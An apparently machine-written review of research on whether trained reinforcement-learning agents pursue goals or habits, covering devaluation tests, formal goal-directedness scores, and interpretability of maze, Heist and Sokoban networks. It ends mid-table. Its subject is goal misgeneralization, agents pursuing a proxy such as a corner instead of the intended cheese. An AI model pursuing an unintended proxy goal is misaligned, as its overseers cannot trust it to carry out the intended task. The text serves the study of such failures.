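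In one experiment, a network of this kind behaved as if it planned. The usual test for planning is the two-step task, where a first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but sometimes to the other, and the chance of reward differs between the stages. When a reward follows an unusual transition, a learner that repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while one that uses its knowledge of the transitions will switch, because the other choice leads to the rewarding stage more often. Recurrent networks can learn to switch, but they have practiced the task through many changes in reward, so switching may be a trained response to a certain sequence of events. *Learning to reinforcement learn* suggests that such networks will often be somewhere between planning and simpler learning.

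The agent paired with the anti-expert also had memory and received its reward as an input, but it still followed the anti-expert. These features seem to help only if training has taught the network that the value of things can change.

### Devaluation tests on trained agents

In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (2024), Han, Doya and colleagues ran a devaluation test on a deep reinforcement-learning agent with a recurrent network. The agent saw a T-shaped maze through a simulated camera and could leave by the left exit for a reward of 1000 or by the right exit for 500. After the agent had learned to go left, the researchers set the left reward to zero.

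They had designed the agent with two sources of behavior. It computed a habitual "intention," a set of four numbers that guides its movement, from what it saw and had recently seen. It also computed a goal-directed intention by searching for numbers that made its internal model predict a given goal image. It then averaged the two, giving more weight to the one with less uncertainty:

z = (z_h/σ_h² + z_g/σ_g²) / (1/σ_h² + 1/σ_g²).

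Here z_h and z_g are the habitual and goal-directed intentions, and σ_h and σ_g are their standard deviations. If σ_h is 0.5 and σ_g is 1, habit has 80 percent of the weight. If practice reduces σ_h to 0.25 and σ_g stays the same, habit's share rises to 94 percent.

Han and colleagues devalued the left exit by replacing the goal image from that exit with one from the right exit. They then recorded the first two trials of 50 agents for each length of training. After 40,000 or 80,000 training steps, the agents clearly shifted to the right exit. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the shift was much less clear. Some agents started toward the left exit and then turned around. When learning continued, agents with more prior training also took longer to adapt. Han and colleagues attribute part of this delay to the goal-directed system, which also needed time to adjust.

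The result resembles the finding that long training makes animals less sensitive to devaluation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes that effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and people, but Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts to produce it in healthy people. Han and colleagues built a place for a goal into their agent and changed its contents by hand. Their experiment therefore shows how a habit could override a goal in such an agent, but not whether ordinary training gives a network like the key collector a goal to override. Belrose and Pope doubt that it does.

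Another group of experiments comes closer to Adams and Dickinson's procedure, because the agents have to learn about the lost value themselves. In the LoCA ("local change adaptation") test, an agent first learns to reach two targets. The experimenter then lowers the reward at one of them and lets the agent gather new experience only near that target. To do well when it starts elsewhere, the agent has to combine the new value with what it already knows about getting to both targets.

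*The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports results for MuZero, an agent that searches ahead using a learned model, on the simple task of getting a car up a hill. MuZero adapted much better than a standard method without a model but still fell well short of ideal planning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) extended the test to a simulated arm that the agent controls from images. The agents were PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn to predict the results of their actions and the reward.

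*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports later experiments with the arm, in which standard PlaNet and Dreamer performed nearly optimally before the change but failed to adapt to it. The cause seems to be how they store experience. An agent that keeps training on its old records learns from data that contradict the new reward, while one that keeps only recent records forgets the rest of the task. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) shows the second problem in DreamerV2, which learned the new reward at the changed target but completely forgot the reward at the other one. When the researchers deleted only the outdated records from the area of the change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted and performed nearly optimally.

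The agents that failed had models for predicting where their actions would lead, but they predicted reward incorrectly. Similarly, rats that had never eaten a food when they weren't hungry kept pressing for it. An agent can therefore fail a devaluation test even if it chooses actions for their predicted outcomes. The key collector's surplus keys would not prove that it acts from habit, even if the test mazes had properly devalued the keys.

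## Formal scores of goal-directed behavior

The methods discussed so far distinguish an end from a habit by using a test designed to separate them. A formal score needs only a record of the agent's path. It measures how much better the hypothesis that the agent pursues a goal fits that path than a rival hypothesis does, so the result depends heavily on the choice of rival. Langosco and colleagues use such a score in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

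### Agents and devices

They took the method from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). In this terminology, an *agent* is a system that an observer describes by the function it optimizes, and a *device* is a system that the observer describes directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The observer calculates how probable the path is under each kind of description:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

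p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

Here τ is the path, R is a reward function that an agent might pursue, and d is a policy with no goal attached. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability of the path if the system follows d. The weights η_agt and η_dev are priors, which state how plausible each goal and each policy was before anyone saw the path. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

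P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

By this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test paths.

A rough example shows why goals often explain paths well. Suppose an agent in a grid has four possible moves and makes the best move toward its goal with probability 1 − ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. If each of T steps has one best move and the agent always makes it, the average is

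∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^T dε = 1/(T + 1).

A 20-step path to one of 400 equally likely squares then has a probability of about 1/(400 × 21), which has a negative natural logarithm of 9.0. Guessing among four moves at every step gives 27.7. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and the goal explanation fits better because the goal is specified only once and every move can then be predicted from it.

### Four scripted paths

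Langosco and colleagues tried the score on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated paths with four rules they wrote themselves, rather than with a trained network. Each rule was meant to imitate one kind of success or failure.

| Path | Rule | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | P(agent), calculated | P(agent), printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999 |
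| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.047 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.999999998 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing policy, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = 1/(1 + e^(14.1 − 30)) = 1/(1 + e^(−15.9)) ≈ 0.9999999,

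and for the capability failure it gives

P(agent | τ) = 1/(1 + e^(72 − 69)) = 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047.

The printed 0.9999 seems to be cut off after four decimal places, since rounding would give 1.0000. The printed 0.0674 is further from the calculated value, but rounding of the inputs can explain it. If 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true gap could be from 2 to 4, which puts the probability between 0.018 and 0.119. A gap of 2.63 gives the printed value.

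The test classified the capability failure as a "device", but the devices predicted its path only about as well as chance. Guessing randomly among four moves for 50 steps gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The devices scored close to this, and the agents did slightly worse, so the classification doesn't mean that some mechanism explained the path. The test separated shortest paths from mostly random ones, but it didn't include a competent habit, which is the case in dispute.

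### Which policies counted as devices

In the appendix of Langosco and colleagues, a device observes only the type of cell ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal), in the direction of its last move. An agent observes its row and column. Agents and devices therefore differ in the information they receive as well as in whether they have a goal.

Even a narrow class of devices like this includes some habits. Orseau and colleagues scored a path that turned whenever it met a wall, and it fit a device better than an agent (20.1 against 45.6, where lower is better). Marton's wall-following tree would probably also be classified as a device, and so would a simple tendency to move right. But the class does not include a mouse that has learned a separate move for each location, however mechanical its behavior is.

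Suppose we add one such habit to the devices. It is a table that lists, for each square, the move that training reinforced there, and all the moves lead to the usual goal square g. On the misgeneralizing path, the table makes the same predictions as the goal "reach g", so both give the path the same probability L. Let v be the prior weight of g among the agents' goals and w the prior weight of the table among the devices. If nothing else fits the path well,

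P(agent | τ) = vL/(vL + wL) = v/(v + w).

With 400 equally likely goals, v is 1/400. Giving the table a weight of 1 percent then lowers the probability of an agent from 0.9999999 to 0.2. The published −ln p_dev of 30 falls to about 12.7, which is below the agents' published 14.1.

Training reinforces moves that lead to reward, so someone who knows the training history should give this table much more weight than a random one. If all 4⁴⁰⁰ tables were equally likely, 1 percent would be far too much for this one. Each new square would then lower the devices' log-likelihood by ln 4, as guessing does, and the agents would keep their lead on a path like this one. The training history should also raise the weight of g as a goal. If the two weights end up equal, the probability of an agent is 0.5, and a longer path won't change it because L cancels. For a reliable habit of this kind, the score only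 reflects the observer's prior opinion. To learn more, an experimenter needs a situation in which the table and the goal lead to different moves, such as an unfamiliar obstacle.

Orseau and colleagues recognize a general version of this problem. If the devices include every computable policy, one of them is an "interpreter" that can run any agent as a device. If describing the interpreter takes c bits, the evidence for an agent over a device can never exceed 2^c to 1. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that penalizes slow computations, but then almost everything may look like an agent, so they add a penalty on goals to compensate.

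Whether a path is classified as an agent's or a device's also depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers. One path headed toward one balloon and then turned toward another. It scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that could switch goals, where a lower score means a better fit.

The method still has some use, but a high score shows only that a goal describes the behavior concisely. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. Their example is the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which is entirely reactive and can play well without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" describes the network far more simply than a list of its weights does. The mouse could likewise get a high score whether it has an end or a habit, because "it heads for the corner" could be a concise description either way. Langosco and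 colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

### Different goals, same behavior

Even if we assume that an agent has an end, its path doesn't reveal that end separately from its beliefs. An agent that wants the coin but expects it at the wall, perhaps because it can't recognize coins elsewhere, acts like one that wants to reach the wall. An agent that maximizes expected utility ranks each action a by

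Σ_x b(x) u(x, a),

where b(x) is the probability it gives to state x and u(x, a) is the value of the action in that state. Only the products matter to its choice, so different beliefs and values can lead to the same behavior.

For example, suppose one agent thinks the coin is at the wall with probability 0.9 and in cell 5 with probability 0.1, and values it at 1 in either place. Going to the wall is worth 0.9 to this agent, and going to cell 5 is worth 0.1. Another agent thinks the two places are equally likely but values a coin at the wall at 1.8 and a coin in cell 5 at 0.2, so the two options are also worth 0.9 and 0.1 to it. The two agents would behave differently only if their beliefs changed. But if both became certain that the coin was in cell 5 and nothing was at the wall, both would go to cell 5, whereas an agent that only wanted to reach the wall would not.

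*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but it also proves a general lemma about goal misgeneralization when goals can't be distinguished in training. Let M* be a causal model of the environment, S the set of training distributions, U the training objective and Ũ some other objective. The environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. The corridor is ambiguous between touching the coin and reaching the wall as long as the coin is always beside the wall.

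The lemma also assumes that, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very poorly by U. If the training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U on S, it may produce one that optimizes Ũ on new distributions, because that agent is also optimal for U throughout training and the training results can't rule it out.

Like the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues about rare exceptions, the lemma shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The lemma also doesn't require the agent to have an end in the sense that matters here. Friedl and colleagues count an agent as pursuing Ũ on the new distributions if its policies there are optimal for Ũ. If the only change is that the coin moves, a policy of always moving right is optimal for reaching the wall, so it counts as pursuing that goal. It would no longer count if the new distributions included a detour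 that first leads left.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish M* from the agent's own model of the environment, which may be wrong. They cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to act optimally under every distribution shift must have learned the true causal structure. The theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, but it suggests that success in very varied tests would make false beliefs a less plausible explanation of the agent's behavior. The agents in the game experiments haven't shown competence across anything like that range.

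### Scores that compare a policy with chance

Later measures drop the class of devices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. With n possible actions at each step, one can write it as

MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π[Σ_t (ln q(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/n))].

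Here π is the observed policy, U is the utility function it might be optimizing, and aₜ is the policy's action in state sₜ. Each model q is as random as possible for a given level of expected utility, and the maximum is over all such levels. The measure can therefore detect an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its expected log probability is

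0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the utility function predicts behavior, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent toward a cliff. The score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the rewarded region, since more policies then do well by accident. But it stayed high when they used whichever utility function best predicted the behavior. The optimal policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares. An agent can therefore seem to have a narrower goal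 than the one it was rewarded for just because part of the rewarded region is closer.

The score compares the goal hypothesis with chance, so a perfectly reliable habit gets a high score. In the corridor's training levels, an agent that only moves right would get the maximum score for reaching the coin. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score describes behavior on a particular distribution. They suggest that "true" goals might be those that still predict behavior when the distribution shifts, but leave this to future work.

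They prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent's score for the step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. In a version of the key game where picking up a key automatically opened a chest, an agent whose only end was to open chests would score at least as high for keys as for open chests, so the score couldn't show whether keys were its end or a means.

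The other theorem is that the MEG score is zero for anything the agent's actions can't affect. In the game experiments, those actions can't affect later episodes, so MEG can't detect an end that extends beyond the current episode.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also compare a policy with chance, but without naming a goal. They consider how likely one is to get the policy π₀ by picking a random reward function and solving for a good policy, relative to picking a policy at random:

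G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy) = c/(1 − c).

A classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy, and c is the probability it gives to "random reward". If c is 0.9, G is 9. The experiment used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores tended to avoid staying in the same state.

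Each policy in these environments is a list of ten actions, one for each state. Optimization may have produced the list, but following it doesn't require predicting anything. This is a reason to doubt Xu and Rivera's suggestion that a policy with a high score would probably have to choose actions for their consequences.

They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B. Some copies received feedback on every token of the text, and others on one random token. A classifier could tell the two groups apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This is evidence that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but it is evidence about goal-directedness only if sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed, which the experiment assumes.

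### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the answer is no. Some of their objections concern cases where measurement fails. If a maze has no cheese, or has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is as good as purposeful movement for getting cheese.

These cases are a weaker objection to MEG than they seem. If every policy achieves the same utility, the only model available to MEG is random guessing, so every policy scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. That interpretation seems right for a mouse that has no opportunity to show its goal.

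Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a case in which two mice try to anticipate each other. Modeling each mouse's reasoning about the other quickly becomes intractable. This is a serious problem for measuring the goals of interacting systems, but not for measuring those of a single mouse in a maze.

Their demarcation problem is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to eat. Adding a condition to a goal gives a new goal, and behavior in the situations tested may fit both. The same problem arises with the agents that detected a yellow line through one color channel, since "yellow things" and "whatever appears in the green channel" were equally good descriptions of their goal in training. An experimenter can distinguish any two descriptions that predict different behavior, but no finite set of tests will rule out all descriptions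 but one.

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, looking inside a system doesn't automatically help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That is a lot to infer from small networks and raw weights, especially since Xu and Rivera's classifier used internal activity instead.

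They conclude more generally that a score reflects the fit between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. This is true of the scores above, as the table of habits shows, and Orseau and colleagues would probably agree. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers are clear about their assumptions. But it doesn't follow that the difference between an end and a habit is only a matter of perspective, because whether the mouse finds another route when a door closes doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

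*Discovering Agents* bases a definition of agency on how a system would behave if its actions had different effects. A system that is not an agent may happen to be optimal for some outcome, but it typically won't adapt when circumstances change. A rock might be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the formal version of this approach gives only a yes-or-no verdict and requires researchers to label some of the variables by hand. Still, the approach rightly emphasizes whether the mouse moves differently once its moves lead somewhere else.

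## What the networks represent inside

You can't tell from an agent's path alone whether it has an unusual goal or a mistaken belief, but you might be able to tell from its network's internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason to decode an agent's internal map of a grid world. Researchers have similarly found signals they could read and edit inside several small game-playing networks, and the edits often changed where the agent went. It is less clear whether any of these signals amounts to an end.

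### Cheese or corner at the fork

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the upper right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, this mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the upper right corner.

The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner run together until they split at a single square, the *decision square*. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. Three distances helped predict whether the mouse reached the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the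 cheese. The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these distances into a probability, predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy on held-out mazes. Always guessing that it would get the cheese would be right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the distances removes more than a third of the errors. Although this mouse is a standard example of goal misgeneralization, it got the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose.

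The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent, while dropping either of the other distances lowers it by less than one point. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an earlier post about the same work, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues show one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

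Mini and colleagues report that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still matters after they control for the number of steps, and they conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. This would be odd in an agent that cared only about how soon it gets a reward, because only steps take time. But the evidence is weaker than for the other two effects. Straight-line distance and number of steps tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. The coefficient for straight-line distance is −0.516 in the regression on three distances but +0.523 in a table for the regression on six, although they write that its sign never flipped. They also fitted the three-distance regression to twelve other mice, trained with smaller or larger cheese regions. More steps made all twelve less likely to get the cheese. Greater straight-line distance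 did so for only eight, made no difference for three and had the opposite effect for one.

Moving up and right can't be the whole explanation, because a mouse that did only that would ignore the cheese. Cue approach fits better, since a nearby object might well attract the mouse more than a distant one, regardless of the walls between them. But cue approach alone doesn't explain why the number of steps matters. In a pair of mazes with equal straight-line distances to the cheese, the mouse was far less likely to go for it when the path was longer.

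If the mouse has ends, it must have at least two, because a mouse whose only end was cheese would have no reason to leave any behind, and one whose only end was the corner would never turn off at the fork. Two competing ends could produce the observed choices. But with the discounting used in training, extra steps reduce the reward very little, so distance should hardly affect such a mouse's choices. Straight-line distance could still matter if the network used it as a rough estimate of the number of steps. The statistics therefore somewhat favor cue approach but don't rule out ends.

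The mouse might also want the cheese and fail to recognize it in unfamiliar places. This would explain why the distance from the corner matters most, but it doesn't fit well with what Mini and colleagues found inside the network.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through its layers, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of numbers, each 16 by 16. The numbers are called *activations*, and each grid is called a *channel*. Positions in a channel correspond roughly to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved too.

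They tested these eleven channels by recording their activations while the network ran on one maze, then using the recorded values to overwrite the same channels while it ran on a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it was in the first maze.

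Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases. In the control, where the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the action changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the choice largely, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

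The result is weaker when averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese positions could differ and by 0.88 percent when they matched. The second change is about 70 percent as large as the first, so something besides the cheese's position accounts for much of the channels' average effect. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller than their hypothesis would suggest, but point out that the average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

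The channels in the mouse's network respond to cheese outside the training region, so when the mouse walks past cheese, the network has probably detected it. Failed recognition is therefore a less plausible explanation for the mouse's behavior than for the CoinRun agent's, though later layers could still fail to use the signal.

### Editing the mouse's target

If these channels guide the mouse, putting a false cheese signal in one of them should redirect it. Mini and colleagues tested this by changing one activation out of 32,768. The activation was in channel 55, one of the eleven, and they set it to +5.5 and let the network finish its calculation as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went toward the place in the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

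The edit worked best for targets near the path from the mouse's start in the lower left to the upper right corner, where the mouse already tended to go. It also made the mouse more likely to reach targets further from that path, but the probability often remained low. For the largest mazes, Turner and colleagues roughly estimated a 50 percent chance of success for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right, with about eleven activations edited.

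Mini and colleagues measured success by the probability that the mouse takes each correct step on the direct path to the target. For a path of t steps with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all eleven channels. The score is an average per step, so it can be high even when the mouse will probably stray. The chance of going straight to a target ten steps away is about 1.3 percent with a score of 0.647 (0.647¹⁰) and about 2.6 percent with 0.695. The mouse might still arrive after a wrong turn. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

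These edits show that the network has some flexibility. Its later layers can guide the mouse through the maze toward a place with no cheese, so they don't depend on a separate response for each familiar arrangement of maze and cheese. However, the mouse had practiced reaching various places in the upper right, and the edits worked best around there.

A different intervention made the mouse ignore the cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square. The difference in activations is the *cheese vector*,

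v = A(cheese) − A(no cheese).

They then subtracted v from the activations wherever the mouse went in that maze. At the starting square, this is certain to make the network act as if there were no cheese, because A(cheese) − v is exactly what it computes without cheese. The effect isn't guaranteed at other squares, because the mouse's own position changes the activations. Even so, in 100 mazes, subtracting v made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behavior incoherent.

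Adding the cheese vector had no such effect. If the vector represented how much the mouse values cheese, adding it should have made the mouse go to the cheese more often, unless the value was already as high as it could get. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a certain place. On this view, subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it makes little difference because the network has already detected the cheese. This explanation predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same position, which the researchers found. In some mazes, subtracting the vector led to the same behavior as removing the cheese from the picture. In others the behavior differed, so hiding the cheese isn't all the vector does.

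A "top-right vector" also worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues made it by comparing a maze with a copy in which the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The two mazes differ only in the visible passage and the cheese, so the vector may make the network respond as if the corner had an open passage.

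### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

A commenter on the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a "cheese-seeking motivation" when it could simply encode where the agent believes the cheese is. When the cheese moves, the agent's belief about its location should change, but its desire for cheese should not.

Turner replied that by a motivation he means a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a certain place and tracks the cheese when there is cheese. On this definition, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is changes its motivation. He added that any motivation must in the end consist of operations that don't look like motivation. Grietzer's reason was that several channels encode the cheese's position, but each seems to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, so they aren't just copies of a single belief. For example, edits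 to channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would allow reliable control of an agent that makes complicated plans. To get such an agent to put red balls in a blue basket, the commenter argued, you would have to know which false belief would make it do that. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how motivations are built than in this kind of control.

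The objection seems right about channel 55. Editing the channel is like changing an agent's beliefs while leaving its values alone. Turner's definition is reasonable, but it is too broad to distinguish pursuing an end from approaching a cue. A moth's nervous system also contains something that tracks a lamp and attracts the moth to a place. To show that the mouse is doing more than approaching a cue when it pursues cheese, an experimenter would have to find that it responds to what reaching the cheese brings about.

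The channels track the cheese, which the designers wanted the mouse to reach, but the wrong goal that might have persisted is the corner. The evidence that the network represents the corner as a destination is much weaker. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network that each seem to mean "go up", "go right", "go down" or "go left". When the cheese is in the training region, these channels lead the mouse to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often point to the upper right. An agent whose end was the corner would need such signals, but so would one that had only learned which way to turn at each kind of junction.

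Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found that a maze network consistently moved toward the top right corner when there was no explicit goal. But the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, when placed in a maze without walls or cheese, heads clearly for that corner only when it is near the edges or the other corners, and shows no clear direction in the middle. This maze is very unlike the training mazes, so the mouse may have lost competence there. If the corner were the mouse's end, though, an empty maze should be the easiest place to reach it.

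### Goals that depend on context

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. Turner argues for this view by pointing out that going to the upper right 5-by-5 region earned no reward in training unless the mouse then found the cheese, so "go to the region" was not a goal that maximized reward. A mouse that had learned the one goal that did, reaching the cheese, would go to the cheese wherever it was. This mouse doesn't, so Turner infers that training produced several goals, each active in different situations.

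The argument is persuasive against the idea that training must select a single goal that scores perfectly. It is less persuasive as evidence that the network has several ends. Calling Belrose and Pope's heuristics "context-dependent goals" wouldn't make them more goal-like. The rule "Go to the upper right, then to the cheese when it is near" also works well in training, and both parts of it could be habits.

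A comment on *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests a simple explanation for the mouse's choice. In this account, some components of the network push toward the cheese and others toward the corner. The network adds up the pushes, and the mouse takes the direction with the larger total. Brown and Young's additive model works in much the same way. Neither account requires the network to compare the outcomes of going each way.

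The mouse's behavior still has more structure than a list of reflexes, since the same position signal can lead it to many different squares by different routes. If the mouse has an end, that end is messy in Carlsmith's sense, spread over redundant channels that don't separate knowing where the cheese is from wanting to go there.

### A trained order of targets in Heist

The University of Cape Town thesis on the game Heist also examined the inside of its agent's network to find out how it chooses among several targets. In a four-armed maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

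In this network, the same channels respond to all three keys and the gem, and the current target shows up in how high or low their activations are. The network doesn't seem to have a separate set of channels for each target, as the mouse's cheese channels might lead one to expect. The researchers therefore tried shifting every activation in a layer by the same amount. Adding 4.8 in a late layer made the agent go for the green key 94 percent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52 percent of the time, and it could still find its way through the maze.

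The researchers explain this with what they call spatial gating. Strongly negative activations mark parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects objects. In one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Raising all the activations may therefore put the network in a state that normally occurs after the agent has taken the blue key, when the green key is next. The researchers are uncertain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

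They also set the activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms. The agent then always went into the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others. It still avoided those three arms when they moved the keys and the gem around. The edit seems to remove information that a region is worth visiting, rather than information about what is in it.

A learned routine explains the results better than a ranking of ends does. The agent acts as if its activations track its progress through a familiar sequence, and changing their overall level can move it to another step. The agent's behavior alone is less informative, because its preference for the blue key is ambiguous in the same way as the pursuit of surplus keys in Keys and Chests.

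The study covers one game and a reduced network with five convolutional layers, and most of the results come from a single point in the network's training. The gating pattern was also present at other points, but the details of individual channels differed. The edits to whole layers push activations outside their normal range, so these edits may redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't normally use to choose targets. The experiment with the arms is better evidence about how the network usually works, because zero is a normal value for these activations.

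*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, another attempt to redirect a small agent, found no general goal-directed reasoning, only "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes". That phrase would also fairly describe much of the evidence from the mouse and the Heist agent.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence that an ordinary reinforcement-learning network can choose its moves by looking ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid with walls until each box is on a target. The agent can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. It therefore needs to anticipate the effects of its moves much more than it would in a loop-free maze.

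In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game without a separate model of its environment. Unlike the mouse's network, this one has memory, and it goes through three rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

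Researchers looked for plans by training simple classifiers, known as *linear probes*, on the network's activations. For each square of the 8-by-8 grid, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. Another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the picture of the level, so the network must already have computed much of this information.

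The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network computed, parts of a route grew forward from a box and backward from a target, and when a direct route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of a level, the predictions became more accurate over those steps, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

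A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plans affect behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a vector w for each of its possible answers, such as "down" or "never". At the relevant square, they changed the activations g to

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size. They ran each test on 200 levels, separately for routes the agent walks and routes along which it pushes a box.

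| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
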